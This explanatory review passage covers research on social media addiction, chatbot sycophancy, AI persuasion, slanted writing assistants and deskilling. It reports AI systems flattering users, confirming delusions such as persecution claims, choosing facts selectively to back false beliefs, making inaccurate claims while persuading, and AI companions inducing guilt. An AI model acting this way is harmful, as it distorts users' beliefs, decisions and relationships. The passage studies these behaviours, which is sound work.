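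*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) measures addiction by splitting it into habit formation, where using something today increases use later, and a self-control problem, where people plan to cut down and then fail to. The evidence comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

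To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Over three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so about a fifth of the reduction lasted. Presumably scrolling also builds habit, so that some of today's wish to scroll comes from earlier scrolling and a feed that serves this wish amplifies something it helped to create.

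To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and users couldn't usually override it on the spot. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89 percent used it. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, and the effect didn't wear off. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

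This complicates the argument that clicks reveal what people want, since paying for a tool that locks you out of an app is also behaviour, and it reveals a wish to use the app less. However, the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers think simply offering the tool would have achieved less.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) combine the results with an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and over 100 for 13 percent. They also find that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so estimates based on asking them would be too low.

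These estimates cover whole apps, including web browsers, so they don't show how much of the unwanted use comes from ranking. They also predate the spread of short videos, which may be harder to stop watching, and they cover adults, while much of the debate and litigation over addictive design concerns children.

People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. The participants who were paid to cut down reported a modest improvement in well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mostly because they concentrated better. Quitting altogether doesn't seem to do much more. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools several experiments in which people deactivated Facebook and finds an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that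 a single platform may be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

### Tools for cutting down

Platforms and phone makers already offer some controls, but these are often easy to bypass or hard to find. Research reviewed in *SwitchTube* (2026) generally finds that stricter tools reduce screen time more, but Apple's Screen Time lets people easily ignore the limits they set. On TikTok, the most effective explicit way to stop seeing something is to mark a video "Not Interested", but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found the option buried in the interface. In a seven-day study of 104 people, *Can't Stop* (2026) compared a pop-up with visual effects and vibrations that grew stronger as people scrolled. How well these gentler interruptions worked depended partly on users' impulsivity and self-control.

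Attempts to reduce use sometimes increase it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made a random group of users more likely to see short clips of celebrities encouraging them to rest. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent.

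Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that they liked them. When these users watched the bedtime clips, the system used that as evidence that they did, and later recommended more celebrity videos. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The platform had tried to support its users' wish to sleep, but its ranking system learned only from what they watched. A limit that blocks the app gives the system no new viewing to learn from.

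## How chatbots echo and reinforce their users' beliefs

A feed influences people mainly by choosing what they see, but a chatbot responds to what they say and can agree with it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, may result partly from training. It can leave someone certain of an idea they had rightly doubted.

### How training rewards agreement

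Developers have traditionally used human ratings to turn a language model into an assistant. People rate or compare replies, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their ratings. The assistant then writes replies to many prompts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to rate agreement highly, the assistant learns to agree. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) add in *Who's in Charge?* that most such ratings capture what people like at the time, which may not serve their long-term interests.

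In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

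The weights matter here much as they do in a feed. In this invented example, training favours whichever reply has the higher total.

| | Main score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if a thumbs-up has a weight of 0.25 | Total if it has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.3 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 1.5 |

The flattering reply wins at any weight above 0.5. Users like it equally well whatever the weight, so the developer's choice of weight determines whether the model learns to flatter them.

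User feedback also made the problem harder to spot. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

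Training on human preferences doesn't always make a model worse in this way. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit behaviour such as confirming a dubious claim or making a moral decision for the user. Choosing replies this way hardly raised or lowered the rate of such behaviour.

### How agreement turns a hunch into a conviction

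Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a colleague is sabotaging their work. They describe three incidents to a chatbot, and each time it agrees that they are probably right. They assume the chatbot is three times as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 4 and each agreement triples them, so the final odds are 27 to 4, a probability of about 87 percent.

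If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the suspicion was true, its agreement is no evidence, and the person should still consider the suspicion 20 percent likely. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which half of the chatbot's replies are automatic agreement and half are honest. Honest here means that the chatbot agrees 75 percent of the time if the suspicion is true and 25 percent of the time if it is false.

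| Agreements so far | If every reply is honest | If half the replies are automatic agreement | If every reply is automatic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 26% | 20% |
| 2 | 69% | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 41% | 20% |

The person who reaches 87 percent has done the arithmetic correctly but misjudged how reliable the chatbot is. Someone who knows how the half-automatic chatbot works should also take any disagreement very seriously, because it disagrees only when it is being honest. One disagreement after three agreements should lower their estimate from 41 percent to 19 percent.

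In practice, users don't know how often a chatbot agrees automatically. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens to users who reason perfectly from the evidence they think they have. Each simulated user starts at 50 percent on some question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and has a conversation of 100 rounds. A round has four steps:

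1. The user voices an opinion. The more strongly they believe something, the more likely they are to say it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial it picks at random, and when it is sycophantic it reports whatever best supports the opinion, even if it has to make something up.
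4. The user updates their belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of only 1.5, so reaching that threshold takes 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it. Spirals almost never happen with an impartial chatbot. They become more common as the share of sycophantic replies rises, and the increase is clear even when that share is one in ten. If every reply is sycophantic, half of the users become sure of the falsehood and half become sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to voice early on.

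Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduces the spirals but doesn't end them. With two true facts to choose from, the chatbot can find one that supports the falsehood 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if it chose at random. A user who keeps hearing true facts that support an idea has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Warning users also helps, but only partly. In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. Spirals become much rarer, but they remain more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of replies are sycophantic. Above 50 percent, spirals become less common because users easily notice such constant agreement. Among warned users, a chatbot limited to true facts causes more spirals than one that makes facts up, presumably because the selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

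The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require a foolish or mentally ill user. It doesn't measure how common spirals are, because Chandra and colleagues chose its numbers for plausibility. The simulated users also hear only from the chatbot, while most real people have friends, newspapers and other ways of finding out they are wrong.

### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each round, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, then received another sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the true rule. A sequence like 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong.

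| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instruction on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 (an OpenAI model from late 2025) had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. It chose examples that fitted what people already thought, which made them slightly surer of a guess that was usually wrong, without needing to flatter them or tell them anything false.

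The task was abstract, lasted about five minutes and had little at stake. The chatbot was also the only source of new evidence, as it was in the simulation. People can check a belief about their job or marriage in other ways, although they may also have a much stronger desire to be right about it.

### Flattery in personal disputes

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on sycophancy, which concern quarrels. The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

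The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, which used imaginary disputes, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it, but it did not influence their judgement more.

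The main weakness is that the study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the flattery. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title gives the critical chatbot's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have become more apologetic only because this chatbot scolded them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that users often took neutral replies as approval.

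Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, and some of the effects on judgement disappeared. In a study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not measurably surer than users of the neutral one. Criticism may therefore account for much of what Cheng and colleagues found, though the results also fit their explanation that people hear neutrality as approval.

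The three-week study did find that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

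### How much flattery people want

In another of these studies, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. People want both to feel understood and to get good advice, so a developer who trains on approval alone is choosing between these wishes for them, much as a platform does when it ranks a feed by clicks.

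Beyond some point, more flattery seems to do little to improve people's opinion of a chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one at 4.47, but their ratings of an ordinary chatbot weren't measurably different from those of the sycophantic versions. The extra flattery didn't make them talk for longer either.

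*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people thought a chatbot was less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. If this result holds more widely, developers have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy but not to add more.

### Sycophantic advice that moderates people

Conlon and Schwardmann also produced the best evidence against the idea that sycophantic chatbots push people further toward what they already favored. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a more sycophantic one, and some to none. Everyone then made a final choice.

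The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

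A biased adviser can still be informative. Someone who has thought of only one side of a question may hear five arguments for that side and three against it that are new to them. Conlon and Schwardmann also think that regular users expect some flattery and discount it, like the well-informed person in the middle column of the belief table. In line with this, the chatbot moderated the views of people who used AI at least weekly more than those of less frequent users.

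This is consistent with the number-sequence experiment. A chatbot can correct a user by presenting three opposing arguments, but not by showing only confirming examples. It also matters whether the user discusses a decision once or returns to the same suspicion for weeks. Conlon and Schwardmann studied single, fairly impersonal decisions, where people had little reason to keep asking until they heard what they wanted.

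The evidence on political attitudes appears mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, while models that the researchers had made explicitly sycophantic sometimes did.

### What happens in real conversations

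For evidence on ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse placed to run their own life:

- *Reality distortion*: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is watching them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
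- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their values, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude has written word for word.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe kind, but it appeared in only about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

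These figures measure the potential for harm, and most of the flagged conversations contain no proof that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which makes harm possible but doesn't show that the doctor has done any. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

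Classification errors could also push the rates the other way. Claude rated the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion.

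These cases, as described, resemble the simulated spirals. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright invention was rare. Users typically brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, asked whether they were right, and built on the answer. In some conversations, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" to claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user.

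In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect advice that people regret, but not false beliefs that they are happy to hold.

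Agreeing with users is often harmless. *Values in the Wild*, a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude conversations that involved subjective questions, found that Claude strongly supported the values users expressed in 28.2 percent of conversations, reframed those values in 6.6 percent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 percent. Supporting someone who values honesty or patience isn't sycophancy, so the ratio of support to resistance doesn't measure how sycophantic Claude was.

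### Romantic relationships with AI

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in intimate, mostly romantic, relationships with chatbots. They conclude that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, which would explain why such relationships seem to help some people and harm others.

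Interviews can suggest this but not establish it. The researchers didn't measure anyone's state of mind before the relationship began, and they recruited people whose relationships were continuing, so the sample leaves out those who had left in relief or distress.

Some of the interviews also describe chatbots that did more than amplify what users brought to them. One woman's AI partner went quiet when she talked about seeing friends and said it hoped she wouldn't forget it, which made her feel guilty. Another user's AI partner accused her of abandoning things and asked how long she would stay interested. These users had wanted affection but ended up reassuring a program that simulated jealousy. Users can shape their partners through written instructions, but it's hard to see this guilt as something they brought with them.

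### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Press reports describe people who came to hold bizarre beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, a pattern journalists often call "AI psychosis". Chandra and colleagues cite nearly 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project and reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths, some of which have led to lawsuits. They describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe.

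A case like this fits the belief loop well, but it is weak evidence of cause. Torres was also taking ketamine, a drug that can itself distort perception, and he took more of it on the chatbot's advice. More generally, events could have happened in any of three orders:

- The person was already ill, and the illness led them to talk to a chatbot for hours. The chatbot would then be a symptom.
- The person had a milder or earlier form of illness, and the chatbot's agreement made it worse.
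- The person was well, and the conversations started the illness.

A count of reported cases can't show whether chatbots contribute to psychosis. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Among a billion chatbot users, there would be 200,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of the people affected would have talked to a chatbot beforehand. A few hundred reports are compatible with no effect, or with a large effect that mostly goes unreported.

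The Claude data don't establish whether users' troubles began before their heavy chatbot use either. Signs of distortion were more common among users who seemed vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. This suggests the trouble often comes first, but Claude judged both distortion and vulnerability from the same conversation, and someone in the middle of a delusion will usually look vulnerable. Better evidence would come from medical records that date the first symptoms and the start of heavy chatbot use, with a comparison group of similar people who used chatbots less.

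The second order seems the most plausible for many of the reported cases, because some chatbots have readily confirmed claims of persecution. It is also the closest to amplification in the ordinary sense. It wouldn't excuse the developer, since a good friend or doctor who heard the same claims would try not to reinforce them.

### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, but sycophancy had not disappeared after OpenAI's experience with it in 2025.

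Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The two results are compatible, because only Conlon and Schwardmann held the messages constant. In the rated conversations, people may have begun to tell Claude about more personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann also scored only each model's first reply. In the Claude data, most conversations with a serious risk of reality distortion got worse as they went on, so a model could do well on a test of first replies and still give in to the user after 50 messages.

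## How chatbots change opinions and habits

A sycophantic chatbot usually pushes people further in a direction they were already taking. Chatbots can also redirect people towards views they initially rejected, and change what people can do without help. In most of the experiments on opinions, researchers gave the chatbot a side to argue for, so the results show how much a chatbot can influence people, but not how often ordinary chatbots do.

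### Persuading people about politics

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards its position, compared with people who had no such conversation.

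Part of the effect comes from the back-and-forth. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages or for ones tailored to the reader. Tailoring also added little in the Hackenburg experiments, only 0.4 points.

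Views about candidates seem harder to shift, at least in the United States. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Smithsonian magazine reports that candidate ratings moved by about 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

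Chatbots that argued for a candidate had more effect on the candidate's opponents than on supporters. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Opponents have more room to move on the scale, which may partly explain the difference. But if the chatbots had only amplified existing loyalties, they would have made opponents more hostile.

Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured ratings of candidates, not votes. Participants in the voter study had also agreed to a discussion and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas an advertisement takes seconds and reaches people who made no such agreement.

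### Why facts persuade, even when they are false

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Giving as much information as possible worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In the Canadian voter experiment, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts.

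Training also made a large difference. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, which were thought to be the same size and differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Smaller developers can use training too. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

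More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was instructed to rely on information, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, but that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

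The falsehoods don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models may make false claims because they run out of true ones when they try to produce as many facts as possible.

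Accuracy also varied in the voter study, where chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of newer models with that of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The people whom the debaters and models tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

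| Who did the persuading | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared text, so a real campaigner who could might close some of the gap.

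Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt lied to. Users can therefore do little to protect themselves by judging how honest a chatbot seems, and its accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and deploy it.

The AI also affected behaviour in a separate experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

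### How long the changes last

Most of the effect of one conversation fades within months. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third remained in the voter study. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

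People who use a chatbot every day might hear the same case many times. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase its persuasive effect. A person might also stop listening, or hear the opposite case from someone else.

Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed their reasons with an AI model that gave them evidence against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a persuasive chatbot leaves people better informed depends on its instructions and accuracy.

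### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

A writing assistant can influence people while they think they are expressing their own views, whereas people talking to a persuasive chatbot can at least see that it disagrees with them.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions supported social media, some had one whose suggestions criticised it, and some had none. Those with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the side it favoured, although they wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the supportive assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those with no assistant.

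Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. The difference makes some sense, since a suggestion that matches your opinion looks helpful.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two similar experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. AI autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect, so the information alone can't explain the result.

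Even the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions seemed to shift their opinions. This finding is less certain than the main result because people who reject every suggestion may have started with different opinions from the other participants.

The other experiment addressed this problem by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of participants who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not change. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand and telling others afterwards did not reduce the shift in either group.

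The researchers don't know why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. The researchers also don't know how long the change lasts, because they measured it only in the short term.

People also defer to an AI that gives no arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

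### How a developer's defaults reach millions of people

A political campaign has to find people and hold their attention, but the developer of a popular assistant already has an audience, so even a slight slant in its answers could matter. In a made-up example, a campaign moves 10,000 people by 10 points each, and an assistant's default setting moves 100 million people by 0.1 points each. The default has a hundred times the total effect, but even an experiment with 77,000 participants might miss a 0.1-point shift.

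*IssueBench* (2025) measures political slant in chatbots' writing, using about 2.5 million realistic requests for help with writing about 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models it tested aligned much more closely with Democratic voters in the United States than with Republican ones, so a user who switched between them would have met much the same slant. The benchmark only measures what models write and can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

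A company can make an assistant more persuasive and less accurate for everyone at once, and users may not know. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and found that the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, while the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's later training caused the difference. The experiments don't prove that the update changed any ordinary user's politics, because the researchers instructed both versions to persuade. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 also reached everyone at once.

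### What people can do once the assistant is gone

An assistant can improve someone's work while reducing what they learn from doing it. To detect this, researchers have to take the assistant away and test people again.

| People and task | Results with the assistant | Results alone afterwards, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 585 adults solving fractions | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |
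| 52 software developers learning a new library | No significant time saved | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| 117 people writing essays | Better essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| 211 undergraduates studying a new topic | Better essays | Test scores 0.28 standard deviations higher at once and 0.21 higher a week later |

The fractions results come from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". After about a dozen problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

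In the researchers' first experiment, the group that had used AI solved 57 percent of these problems and the comparison group solved 74 percent. The AI group also skipped more of them (20 percent against 11), which the researchers interpret as giving up more easily. But they had excluded people who did badly during practice, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

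A second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand and produced the smaller gap in the table. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The AI group probably did worse because they had practised less or were annoyed at losing the help, since a quarter of an hour with a chatbot can't have erased what adults know about fractions.

The losses were concentrated among people who mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. The difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of asking for answers, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who reported not using it solved 89 percent, well above the comparison group, although neither group had AI help. The non-users must have differed in some other way, perhaps in motivation.

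*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that in a programming trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, the lowest quiz scores were among developers who delegated the work to the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an essay study of 117 people, which found that those with ChatGPT monitored their own work less.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite overall effect. Undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. These students did better than the rest on tests taken without AI, and a week later they also wrote better essays without it.

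The students used AI differently from most people in the fractions experiment. Of the students who used it, 61 percent worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9 percent mostly had it do the work. The students also knew that their task was to learn, and their pay depended on how well they performed, while participants in the fractions experiment were paid the same regardless of performance. AI seems more likely to help people learn when they have a reason to learn, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

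Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and looking things up. A student at home could instead use the time saved to watch television.

A developer can influence how people use an assistant. In a trial at Turkish high schools, which Liu and colleagues cite, practising maths with GPT-4 made students worse at solving problems alone. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions avoided some of this harm. When a student wants both to finish an assignment and to do well in an exam, the assistant's design affects which wish prevails.

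Existing expertise may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Senior lawyers may be better at recognising what is good about a draft and learning from it.

The evidence on doctors is mostly observational. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in about 28 percent of patients before its introduction and about 22 percent afterwards. The doctors may have become less attentive, but their patients or workload may also have changed.

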